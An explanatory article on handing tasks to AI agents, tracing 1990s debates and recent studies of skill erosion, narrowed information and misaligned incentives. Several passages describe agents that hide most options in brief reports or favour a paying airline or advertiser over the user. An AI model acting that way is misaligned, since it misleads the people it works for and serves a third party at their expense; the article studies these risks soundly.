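# Delegating tasks to AI agents: skill loss, information bubbles and misaligned incentives

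## What does it mean to hand a task to an AI agent, and who first raised these worries?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal for someone over several steps, using tools and taking actions without approval for each one. People use agents to write software, research questions, shop and answer correspondence. Delegation means handing an agent a task with some authority to decide how to do it, and the principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. Critics worry that people will lose skills they stop using, that an agent that tailors information to its user will narrow what that user sees, and that the agent may pursue something other than what the user wants. Versions of all three worries were in print by 1995, when hardly any working agents existed.

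### One delegated task

Suppose a woman in Leeds has a meeting in Lisbon on Wednesday morning. She types a goal for an AI agent: "Get me there by Tuesday evening, with two nights in a hotel near the venue, for no more than £600 in total." The agent consists of a large language model, which produces text in response to text, and ordinary software that turns some of that text into action. The model first writes a plan to find flights and hotels, check the total, book, and update the calendar.

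The model then makes tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format, such as a search for Tuesday flights from Leeds or Manchester. The surrounding software runs the search and returns the results to the model, which uses them to produce its next request. This loop may run dozens of times, and the plan can change along the way, for instance if the cheap flights all land after midnight.

The agent may also use agent memory, the notes about a user that an assistant keeps from one session to the next. These might record that she has avoided early departures and usually stays in chain hotels. If so, the agent may reject a 6.40 flight before she hears of it, even though it would save her £90. The agent then buys the ticket with her stored card, reserves the room and adds both to her calendar. Finally, it sends her a report, perhaps four lines long, giving the flight, the hotel, the total of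 £571 and a booking reference.

A chatbot that only answers questions might have listed the airlines on the route and suggested a district to stay in. She would then have searched, compared, chosen, and checked the dates herself before paying. The agent does all of that for her. If the search returned 140 flights, she sees one, and the agent's report may not mention the other 139. To check the choice properly, she would have to repeat much of the search, which is the work she wanted to avoid by delegating.

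Chatbots and agents overlap in practice. Many chatbots can search the web, and a user can have an agent stop for approval before it spends money. The worries about delegation depend on how much of the searching, comparing, choosing and checking the person still does.

### The quarrel of the 1990s

The early case for agents was about overload. In 1994, in remarks collected by Elon University, Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the MIT Media Lab, argued that existing software made users start every task and monitor every event themselves, and that untrained people would not cope with the coming networks that way. *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*, her article from that year, also excerpted in the Elon collection, centers on the image of a "personal assistant" that learns from its user and from other users' agents. In 1995 she said that agents would always make mistakes, but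 that anyone who delegates to a human also gives up some accuracy, and she saw no other way to get through the work.

In *Intelligence Augmentation*, an interview with the literary agent John Brockman, Maes (1998) said she aimed to extend people's minds, which did not require the software to be clever. A monitor in the refrigerator could keep track of the milk. A newspaper agent could detect that a reader opened every article about Apple and offer to highlight them. Other agents used collaborative filtering, which finds users with similar tastes and recommends what they liked. Maes, who enjoyed eating brains and kidneys, wanted restaurant recommendations from people who ate the same things rather than from the average diner.

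In his 1995 essay *Agents of Alienation*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier called the idea of intelligent agents "both wrong and evil". He admitted that few products with agent features had shipped; his examples were Microsoft's Bob, a cartoonish helper program, and Apple's Newton, a handheld organiser. He argued that a person defers to a program because it is supposed to be smart, comes to think of it as something like a person, then thinks of himself as something like the program, and ends by keeping to the categories that the software can represent. Lanier thought users were making themselves dumb so that the agent would look smart. As evidence he pointed to Newton owners, who in his view favoured tasks that fit a database.

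This differs from deskilling, in which a person loses a skill through lack of practice. Lanier describes users who limit their habits and wants to suit a machine, which could happen to someone whose skills were intact. He offered an observation and an argument but no measurements.

Lanier's other objections, which he treated as practical ones, have held up better. He argued that an agent would have a "cartoon model" of its user, and that the model would reinforce itself because the user would see the world through it. An interest in Balinese ritual would become an interest in travel, and then in a travel game show. He expected advertising to become the art of controlling agents, by bribery or hacking. In *My Problem with Agents*, a shorter piece for *Wired*, he predicted "counter-agent agencies" that would learn how agents worked inside and build offers to attract them. Anyone without that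 knowledge would attract no agents and become invisible. He asked readers to imagine this happening to an agent that was choosing their medicine or their children's schooling.

Better agents would not have satisfied Lanier, because he thought the only difference between an agent and an ordinary filter was the psychology of the user, who has agreed not to look inside. He would have had no objection if people had an editor to inspect and change the profile, but he thought the program would then no longer be an agent. According to Lanier, Nicholas Negroponte, also of MIT and a leading advocate of agents, replied that making this argument in public was "irresponsible".

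Maes, who debated Lanier on the website HotWired, conceded more. Adapting the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, she told Brockman that every extension of ourselves is also an amputation, and that people had lost their old tricks of mental arithmetic to the pocket calculator. She was happy to lose the skill of checking for milk. Other tasks called for care, either because people might want to keep the ability or because the agent was not good enough to do the whole job. Maes, an advocate of agents, therefore made the argument about deskilling more clearly than Lanier, their fiercest critic.

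Maes also granted that a news agent could give its reader "tunnel vision" by narrowing its selection each month until only one type of story was left. She proposed leaving the newspaper whole and having the agent highlight articles in it. On the worry about commercial control, she said that the profile should belong to the user, and she cited a technical standard that her company Firefly had proposed with Netscape. Brockman doubted that firms with something to sell would build agents on those terms and asked whether she was being naive, but she didn't think she was. Elsewhere, a critic asked whether people are no more than a set of regular patterns, and Maes replied that agents automate only the predictable parts of a person's behaviour.

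The two sides were closer than their tone suggests. A highlighted newspaper keeps every article in view, and it might well have passed Lanier's test. But highlighting suits agents that recommend much better than agents that act, because an agent that books a trip leaves the user no other options to browse unless it is made to show a shortlist before it buys.

Travel booking had already supplied a warning. In *Agents and Angels*, a chapter of their book *The Social Life of Information*, John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid recalled that American Airlines' reservation system ostensibly found all available flights but subtly favored American's own. They also cited the discovery that publishers had paid Amazon for some of its book endorsements. They pointed out that a customer who gets a poor recommendation cannot easily tell whether the agent is inept or corrupt. Even an agent that is not corrupt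 can fail its principal by doing exactly what it was told. Good human assistants disobey when circumstances change. A sensible broker, for example, would hold back an order in a market with too few buyers, but the online trading systems of the time executed the order as given.

By 1998 the subject had reached the newspapers. In *Will Software Agents Rob Us Of Our Identities*, Rushkoff (1998) described a film-finding program that learned its user's tastes and then showed only the titles it predicted the user would like. He worried that people who send out agents are several steps removed from the effects of their own actions. A later academic paper, *Unplanned effects of intelligent agents on Internet use* (Serenko, Ruhi and Cocosila, 2007), examined the side effects that build up over time when agents are used for information and commerce. It listed security overload and other operational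 burdens for organisations, and skills erosion, social detachment, damaged trust and a loss of privacy at the cultural level. Social detachment is a natural addition to Lanier's charges, since many delegated errands used to involve dealing with somebody. The paper names and classifies these effects but does not establish how large they are.

### Where the worries stand in 2026

Working AI agents are now available to the public, but far fewer people use them than use chatbots. Rijo (2026), in *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them*, reported from a survey of 7,675 people that 8% of US adults use agentic AI and 18% call agents a good idea. By contrast, 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, according to Pew Research Center figures cited in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). The figure for agents may soon be out of date,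 since the share of adults using AI of any kind at least six days a week rose from 8% to 19% between March and August 2026, according to Edelman in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*.

Because of this gap in use, what people say about their experience of AI is mostly about chatbots. For example, in *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) polled US adults who use large language models and found that 39% felt they were growing overly dependent on them for answers, while 22% said they had felt manipulated. These responses show that Lanier's worries are no longer confined to specialists, but they cannot establish that anyone's skill has declined or that any system was working against its user.

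The broadest recent survey of possible harms from AI agents at work is *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, by La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026). They took 2,078 computer-based tasks from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations, and had the language model gpt-4o-mini write up to five risk scenarios for each. They sorted the resulting 8,356 scenarios into categories. The largest, at 30.6%, was erroneous actions, in which the agent misreads a situation, gives wrong advice or carries out the task badly. Capability erosion was second, at 21.3%.

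The agent assisted a worker in about 97% of the capability erosion scenarios and replaced one in only 3%. Most of them (1,420 out of 1,782) described people who stop questioning or independently judging what the agent produces, so the skill they lose is often the ability to supervise it. These scenarios suggest that keeping a human involved does not guarantee that the human will stay able to intervene. Capability erosion was rated as "limited" in severity in 79% of cases, compared with 12% for erroneous actions.

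These findings describe the risks a language model lists when prompted. La Malfa and colleagues warn that the shares do not estimate how often anything happens in real workplaces, and the prompt influenced the result, since it told the model to consider how people interact with agents as well as how agents malfunction. Forty-five workers rated the plausibility of scenarios from their own occupations at 4.03 out of 5 on average, but plausible scenarios are not necessarily common. The argument for the method is that gradual skill loss seldom produces an incident that anyone would report, so databases of past accidents will miss it.

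The other two worries are hard to find in these figures. No top-level category deals with a narrowed view of the world, and manipulative behaviour by agents accounts for only 8 scenarios in the collection. The large share of erroneous actions should not count towards misaligned incentives, because an agent can make a mistake, such as booking the wrong day, without anyone gaining from it.

### What would count as evidence

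The worry about skill is that people who delegate a task will become worse at doing it themselves, and that beginners will never learn it, which researchers call never-skilling. Testing this requires measuring how well people do the task without the AI, because good results with the AI don't show whether they have the skill. If people randomly assigned to delegate later did worse alone than people assigned to do the work by hand, that would support the worry. Random assignment is important because people who choose to delegate may have been weaker or busier from the start. If both groups performed equally well without the AI after months of delegation, that would be evidence against the worry.

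A filter bubble is a narrowed range of information produced by fitting what a person sees to their past behaviour or views. To test for one, a researcher could give an agent the same request with and without its stored notes about the user, and count the distinct sources or viewpoints it returns. A range that shrinks as the notes accumulate would support the worry. A range as wide as people find by themselves would be evidence against it, which is a fair comparison because nobody searching by hand reads everything. Lanier also raised the opposite possibility: programs have more in common with one another than people do, so agents could become a bottleneck that gives everyone much the same material. This homogenisation shows up only in comparisons between users, so a study that looks for separate bubbles could miss it.

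An AI agent has misaligned incentives when the reward that shapes it, or the revenue of the company behind it, depends on something other than what the user wants. Economists study the general problem in principal-agent theory. A single overpriced flight booking is weak evidence of misaligned incentives. A pattern that follows the reward is stronger evidence, such as an agent that starts to favour one airline when that airline pays a commission, although the traveller's instructions have not changed. If the agent makes similar errors with all airlines, and those errors don't change with the commission, incompetence is the more likely explanation.

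## How could handing over a task weaken the skill to do it?

Delegating a task could leave people less able to do it in at least four ways. Two of these are that skills decay without practice and that beginners never develop them ("never-skilling"). In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) also describe "mis-skilling" in medical training, where a learner picks up a flawed skill that passes for a real one.

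Delegation may also reduce effort. A person used to instant answers may still have the skill but concentrate less or give up sooner. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, quotes researchers who studied colonoscopy in Poland and think that constant exposure to AI can make doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. Someone who is only making less effort might recover as soon as they have a reason to try, while someone who has lost the skill has to relearn it. A single test with the AI switched off can't distinguish reduced effort from lost skill.

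The remaining route, job redesign, doesn't require any individual to lose skill. An employer reorganises the work so that it no longer calls for the skill, then hires people who never had it. Harry Braverman made this argument about industrial labour in 1974. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) describe his idea of deskilling as a deliberate strategy in which managers move tasks to less skilled workers to gain control and cut costs. They call their own subject "skill erosion" to distinguish it from Braverman's, which concerns what jobs demand and who controls them.

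In *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, published in Communications of the ACM, Matt Beane of the University of California at Santa Barbara says that factory machinery eliminated specific roles in the nineteenth century and usually lowered the pay of people whose jobs centred on them. He also says that AI helps senior engineers work faster but can harm juniors, who benefit from working alongside experts. If seniors no longer need juniors' help, this change in how the firm organises its work becomes one cause of never-skilling, in which juniors don't acquire the skill in the first place.

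### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how automation undermines its operators. It is mainly about people who run industrial processes, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave them the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. In practice, the operators watch the system and take over when it fails.

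A person who takes over from an automated system needs skill, but the automation has removed the practice that maintained it. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has only been monitoring may have become inexperienced. When a person has to step in, something has probably gone wrong with the plant, so the job requires more skill than usual.

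She made a similar argument about knowledge. People retrieve what they know more easily if they use it often. They also learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, so classroom teaching without practical exercises doesn't help much. Bainbridge described never-skilling decades before the term became common in discussions of AI. She reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

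Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a firm installs a computer because it makes better and faster decisions than the operator, the operator cannot check those decisions one by one.

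Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training. They hardly ever fail, so their operators don't get the practice that frequent alarms would give them. Some operators also disliked having less to do. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, they switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present.

Bainbridge's paper is an argument based on other people's studies, and parts of it fit AI agents better than others. A traveller whose agent has booked the wrong hotel can usually take an hour to sort it out, but the operator of a failing reactor cannot. However, she also noted that manual operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A programmer who takes over from an agent halfway through a job lacks that feel, even if she programs as well as ever. Researchers who interrupt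 people in the middle of a delegated task could mistake this unfamiliarity for a loss of skill.

### A simple model of decay

The argument about practice fits into one line of arithmetic:

next period's skill = (1 − d) × skill + g × practice

Here d is the share of the skill a person loses each period, g is what a full period of practice adds, and practice runs from 0 to 1. Suppose, for illustration, that d and g are both 0.1. Someone who starts with a skill of 1 and practises fully loses 0.1 each period, gains 0.1 back, and stays at 1.

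Now suppose she delegates most of the work, so her practice falls to 0.2. After one period her skill is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, a drop she might not notice. After 12 periods it is about 0.43. It tends towards 0.2, where her remaining practice replaces the skill she loses. The same equation applies to a beginner, whose skill starts at 0.

| Periods | Expert, practice cut to 0.2 | Beginner, practice 0.2 | Beginner, full practice |
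|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| 12 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| Eventually | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The expert and the beginner who delegate end up at the same skill level, although only the expert has lost skill. Recovery is also slow. If the expert returned to full practice after period 12, she would need another 12 periods to reach a skill level of about 0.84.

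The model covers decay and never-skilling but has no term for effort, and it treats a skill as a single quantity, though parts of it may fade at different speeds. For delegation, the main uncertainty is what counts as practice. If checking an agent's work closely exercises the skill half as well as doing the work, neither practice nor skill falls below 0.5 for someone who checks everything. If she only glances at the final report, that may count as almost no practice.

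### When the skill is catching errors

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, apply the same bookkeeping to the skill of catching errors without the automated checker that normally catches most of them. Li Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their example is an organisation that uses AI to help maintain its software. Staff review the changes, but an automated service does much of the detailed checking. If the service goes down, or the software changes in a way the service can't handle, experienced staff are supposed to check the work themselves, but they may no longer be able to.

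Gan and Gan first express skill as a probability of catching an error. They use signal detection theory, which measures how well a person tells faulty work from sound work with a number called d′. To calculate d′, they convert the share of errors caught and the share of sound work wrongly rejected (false alarms) into positions on a bell curve, then subtract the second from the first. The measure includes false alarms because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

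In the model, the squares of the d′ values add up across independent sources of evidence. In one case, the ability people have without special training contributes 0.25, the staff's trained skill adds 2.46, and the checker adds 6.25. The total is 8.96, so d′ is about 2.99. With false alarms held at 5%, the organisation catches 91.1% of errors. Without the checker, the total falls to 2.71 and d′ to about 1.65, and the organisation catches 50% of errors at the same false-alarm rate.

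Gan and Gan's second addition is to let the organisation choose how much practice to fund, weighing the cost of practice and training against the harm from missed errors. Extra human skill prevents fewer errors while a good checker is working, so the organisation pays for less of it. They simulated three organisations that differed only in the quality of their checkers, then cut off the checkers after a long period without failures.

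| Quality of checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught with checker | Caught when it first fails | Caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| High | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation in this simulation lets the skill decline even though it foresees the loss and bears the full consequences of every missed error. Over a long run that includes periods when the checker works and periods when it fails, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the worst. During failures, however, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%.

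The gap narrows within ten periods only because rebuilding begins immediately and takes effect in the next period. In a separate calculation, Gan and Gan suppose that new training takes four periods to help and that staff lose 10% of their skill each period. Staff would then need to start with a skill level of 1/0.9³, or about 1.372, to stay at or above 1 throughout the wait.

All of these figures come from chosen parameters, so they show that the mechanism is coherent but don't measure its size. The result also depends on human skill and the checker being substitutes. Some tools instead make expert judgement more valuable, and improving such a tool could give an organisation a reason to keep more skill.

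Gan and Gan propose testing whether skill declines by giving teams a checking tool in a random order, so that every team eventually gets it but some have it for longer than others. Researchers would measure each team's expertise beforehand, record how much its members practise, and periodically test them without the tool on work containing planted errors. A separate randomised training programme would show whether replacing the lost practice prevents a decline. If teams practised less but still caught as many errors without the tool, the assumed loss of skill would be weak for that task.

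The study would need to be large. A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases estimates the squared d′ with a standard error of about 0.8, more than twice the decline of 0.37 that the model implies for one period without practice. Researchers would have to use many more cases, test repeatedly, or pool results across teams.

### Pilots, drivers and accountants

Aviation has the longest record. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with parts of the automation turned off. Their ability to scan instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, though only two said they ever practised with all the automation off.

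The pilots did worse at navigation, which they had to do by radio beacons, without the computer that normally follows a route entered before departure. All had trained in this, but none still practised it. Only one got through the arrival, approach and abandoned landing without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six failed to fly the published heading after abandoning the landing. The serious mistakes came from losing track of where they were and what had to happen next. The pilots had not forgotten the procedure, since they could still tune the beacons.

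The researchers also introduced instrument faults and secretly disabled the warnings. Nearly all the pilots remarked that something was wrong, but 12 of the 16 followed a faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude. Pilots who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots lose the skill when they stop following what the automation is doing. Inattentive people may also just navigate worse. The experiment had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group, so it can't show how much anyone had declined.

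Gan and Gan cite another study, of 126 airline pilots, in which recent flight practice predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flying experience did. This roughly fits the simple model. They also report that the US aviation regulator, worried about a rise in handling errors, encouraged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, a government audit found that the regulator was not well positioned to determine how often pilots were flying manually.

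The evidence that satellite navigation weakens navigation skill is weaker than commonly believed. In *GPS use and navigation ability* (2024), Miola, Muffato and colleagues reviewed 23 studies and pooled the results of 18. GPS use was associated with slightly poorer knowledge of the surroundings (a correlation of −0.18) and a poorer self-reported sense of direction (−0.25), but was not significantly linked to the ability to find one's way. The reviewers judged 69% of the studies to be at moderate or high risk of bias. Among studies that had people use GPS and then tested their knowledge of the area, two found that it hurt, two found that it helped, and two found no difference. These experiments mostly tested whether people learn a new place while a device guides them, which is closer to never-skilling than to losing an existing skill.

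Showing that a skill decays requires following the same people over time. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 regular drivers in virtual mazes and retested 13 of them about three years later. Those who had used GPS more in between showed a steeper decline in spatial memory. The heavier users' reliance on GPS did not come from feeling that they had a poor sense of direction. Dahmani and Bohbot take this as a sign that GPS caused the decline, though 13 people is a very small sample for that conclusion.

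Contrary evidence comes from a much larger study, *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* (Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed and tested 895 drivers aged 65 or over. More frequent GPS users rated their own sense of direction lower but did no worse on objective tests of orientation. Most likely, people who doubt their sense of direction use GPS more, which would also explain part of the correlation in the pooled studies.

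The closest precedent for delegating office work is a case from Finland. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a company whose accountants had relied on a program with no AI in it to manage fixed assets. The program calculated depreciation for both the accounts and the tax return, which follow different rules in Finland, and filled in the tax forms. The accountants had used it for over a decade according to the 2018 paper, or seven years according to the 2023 follow-up. In 2015 the company switched to a general accounting system that left most of this work to the accountants.

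One accountant found that she had forgotten how to do the work without the program, and another had never done it that way. They also couldn't say which features the new system needed, because they didn't know everything the old one did. They had missed one step, allocating depreciation differences, for up to two years, and discovered this when the balance sheet didn't match.

The program had been so reliable that nothing exposed the accountants' loss of skill while it was running. It came with explanations of its logic, which they rarely read, and they paid little attention in seminars on tax changes because they knew the program would handle them. In their 2023 paper, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which reliance makes people complacent, so they stop keeping up their competence and checking the results, and as their skill erodes they rely on the program more. In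 the simple model practice stays at 0.2, but in this circle it would keep falling, and skill would fall below 0.2 too.

Only three of the people interviewed had worked with both systems, and the evidence of lost skill is self-reported. The case is good evidence that a loss can go unnoticed for years, but it gives little indication of how often this happens.

### Part of a task or all of it

None of these researchers compared an AI agent with a more limited tool, so any claim about which routes to skill loss an agent strengthens is inferred from older systems. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues noted in 2018 that some studies of business software found deskilling, while others found that workers gained new skills in using the system. They suggested that the findings may differ partly because some software aids a decision and other software carries out a whole process.

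Skills should decay faster with an agent than with a tool that helps with only part of a task, because the person gets less practice. A writer using a spellchecker still decides what to say and in what order, but an agent that answers the letter may leave the writer only to approve it. The agent also takes over planning and tracking progress, the kind of skill the pilots had retained least well. Cockpits have both kinds of automation. The flight director shows pilots which control movements to make, and they make them, while the flight management computer follows a route they typed in before takeoff, which is much closer to delegation. But Casner and colleagues thought that even following the flight director's commands probably gave pilots too little practice to keep their instrument scanning sharp.

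An agent probably strengthens never-skilling even more. A trial with software engineers suggests that beginners can learn less even when a tool only assists them. But they still have to ask for each piece of help and put the pieces together. Someone who has only received finished work may not know what the steps are, like the accountants who had never heard of the allocation.

The effect on effort is harder to predict. People working on a problem are tempted to give up when they can get an instant answer. An agent that works alone for an hour doesn't create that temptation, because its user never started the task. A habit of giving up early could just as well come from using chatbots. But an agent's user is left mostly with monitoring, where attention slips easily. The pilots reported unrelated thoughts 20% of the time when the computer was navigating and 5% when they navigated themselves.

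AI agents may increase skill loss most through job redesign. As long as a tool handles only part of a task, the employer needs someone who can do the rest. Once an agent can finish the task, the employer can hire people without the old training just to supervise it, and pay them less. Those supervisors would be in the position Bainbridge described, responsible for catching failures in work they had never learned to do.

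## How do people perform when the AI is taken away?

In most experiments so far, people who had help from an AI did worse once it was gone than people who had never had it. The differences are mostly modest, and nearly all the experiments tested people within minutes of the help. Field evidence is mixed. After clinics in Poland introduced AI, their doctors found fewer precancerous growths when working without it than they had before, but doctors in Norway did about as well without AI after using it as they had before. All of these studies measure unassisted performance, which is how well a person does a task without AI. Almost all concern chatbots or tools that help with one step of a task, and only one experiment gave people an AI agent.

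### Fifteen minutes of help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people recruited online in the United States. In the first trial, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. One group had the chatbot GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given the chatbot each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the result. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on getting answers right.

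People who had used the AI solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% in the control group. Part of this gap arises because more of the weakest participants were excluded from the control group. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, where someone who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying the AI's answers.

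The researchers fixed this in a second trial with 667 people. Everyone took a short test before any help was available, and the researchers used only that test and an attention check to decide who stayed in. The control group also had a sidebar that later vanished, so the change of screen couldn't explain the result. The two groups now lost similar shares of people (11.7% and 12.9%), and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. A third trial used reading comprehension practice questions for the SAT, a US college entrance exam.

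| Trial | People analysed | Solved alone after AI help | Solved alone, control group | Skipped after AI help | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The difference in skipping was statistically significant in the first and third trials but not in the second, which was the largest.

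These results are not evidence of skill loss, because adults don't forget fractions in 15 minutes. The control group had practised more and had seen the correct solution after each mistake. The AI group may also have tried less hard. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder. Skipping explains at most about half of the gap. If people had correctly solved every problem they skipped, the gaps would have shrunk from 17, 6 and 13 points to 8, 3 and 6. The rest comes from wrong answers, which could be due to carelessness or lack of practice.

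Performance seemed to depend heavily on how people had used the AI. In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group.

People chose for themselves how to use the AI, so these results don't establish that answers do harm and hints don't. The 37 who said they hadn't used it at all solved 89%, 12 points more than the control group, although both had worked through the problems on their own. These 37 were probably more able or more motivated from the start. The groups didn't differ significantly on the initial test, but it had only three easy problems and could have missed a difference. The people who asked for answers may likewise have been weaker or less motivated to begin with.

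### Learning something new

A trial with software developers is closer to a test of never-skilling. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 developers to complete two tasks with Trio, a package of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. Half could use a chat assistant that saw their code and could write the whole solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI. Lenharo reports that the AI group scored 50% on average and the control group 67%, and that both groups could search the web during the tasks. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, although everyone in it finished the second task, while four of the 26 people in the control group did not.

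The quiz covered concepts, reading code and finding errors. The AI group's lower scores show that they were less prepared to check someone else's code, which is the skill an agent's user needs. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The control group had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them without help. Shen and Tamkin didn't test writing code, because an AI query or a web search easily corrects slips of syntax. The result therefore doesn't show that the AI group would have written worse programs with Trio, since a developer who forgets how a package handles errors can look it up.

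Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the developers' screens and sorted those with the assistant by how they had used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then delegated everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it check and fix code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
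| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny, with the best score coming from just two people, and the developers again chose their own approach. The four who had the assistant write everything worked most like users of an agent, and they finished fastest but learned little. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to cause a larger loss than chat assistants, because composing a question makes people think about the task and agents require less of that thinking.

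Studies in this field have trouble keeping participants from using AI. In Shen and Tamkin's early pilot studies on one recruitment platform, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then changed platforms and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues only asked participants not to use outside help, so some may have cheated, and it's hard to say which group that would have favoured.

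*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result over a longer period in high school mathematics. In this field experiment, some students had a GPT-4 chatbot while they practised. Their practice scores rose by 48%, but in a later exam without the chatbot they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. Students who used a version designed to guide them rather than give them answers did not show this harm, although Liu and colleagues describe the protection as partial.

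AI can also improve what people can do alone. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a 2024 study of 274 people, compared hints from ChatGPT with hints from human tutors and with no help. Learning gains were 17% with ChatGPT's hints and 1.85% with no help, and the gains from ChatGPT's hints did not differ statistically significantly from those with the tutors' hints. Unlike the chatbot in the fractions trials, which could do all of the work, a hint leaves some of it to the learner.

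In another experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 people solved logic puzzles in which they put six objects in order using five clues. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. During the middle phase, two groups could give up a small number of points to learn the correct position of one object, and one of these groups had to give up more points than the other. The third group had no help. The researchers called the help AI assistance, but it was a simulation that was always right.

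In the final phase, without help, the three groups were equally accurate. Those who had been offered cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had never had help. Their speed at placing objects correctly also improved less over the experiment, but this difference was significant only by a lenient statistical test. Unlike the participants in the fractions trials, these people earned money for each puzzle they solved in the final phase. That may be why their accuracy held up, but the tasks are too different for us to be sure.

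Wu and colleagues also found that people improved more if they spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking for help. Once the researchers accounted for this, the number of requests for help made no clear difference. People chose how long to work alone first, so this result too may partly reflect ability or motivation.

The best-known result on writing comes from Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), who recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with a chatbot, with a search engine or with neither. In the first session, 83% of the chatbot users couldn't accurately quote from the essay they had just written, according to Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, treats the result as "suggestive at most" because the study is small and a published comment criticised its analysis. The chatbot users may also still write as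 well as before, since being unable to quote an essay doesn't show a loss of writing skill.

### An agent compared with a chatbot

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a version of noughts and crosses with a five-by-five board and two moves per turn. One randomly chosen group used a coding agent that edited their files and asked them to accept or reject each change. The rest used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. None of the students knew that a test would follow.

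The agent's users finished sooner and met more of the requirements. They then did much worse on 12 questions about their own code, which they had to answer without looking at it, apart from the snippets in the questions. The gap was more than 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call large. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores are spread.)

Next, the students had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. The agent was no longer available, but everyone could use the restricted chatbot, because the researchers thought a complete ban on AI would be hard to enforce. This part therefore doesn't measure fully unassisted performance.

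The former agent users did slightly better at adding the features. Balepur and colleagues report that the other students did better after adjusting for the quality of each student's starting code, and they conclude that the agent users had an advantage only because they started with better code. That is plausible, but the adjustment could mislead. A student who wrote equally good code without the agent was probably a stronger programmer, and the researchers' short background quiz would only partly correct for this difference in ability. The firmer finding is that the agent users understood their programs less well but could extend them about as well as the other students.

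Balepur and colleagues also point out that understanding a particular program is different from being able to program. A student who can't remember what a function in this game does may not have lost any general programming skill. The agent's users may have lacked the feel for work in progress that Bainbridge's operators came in early to get.

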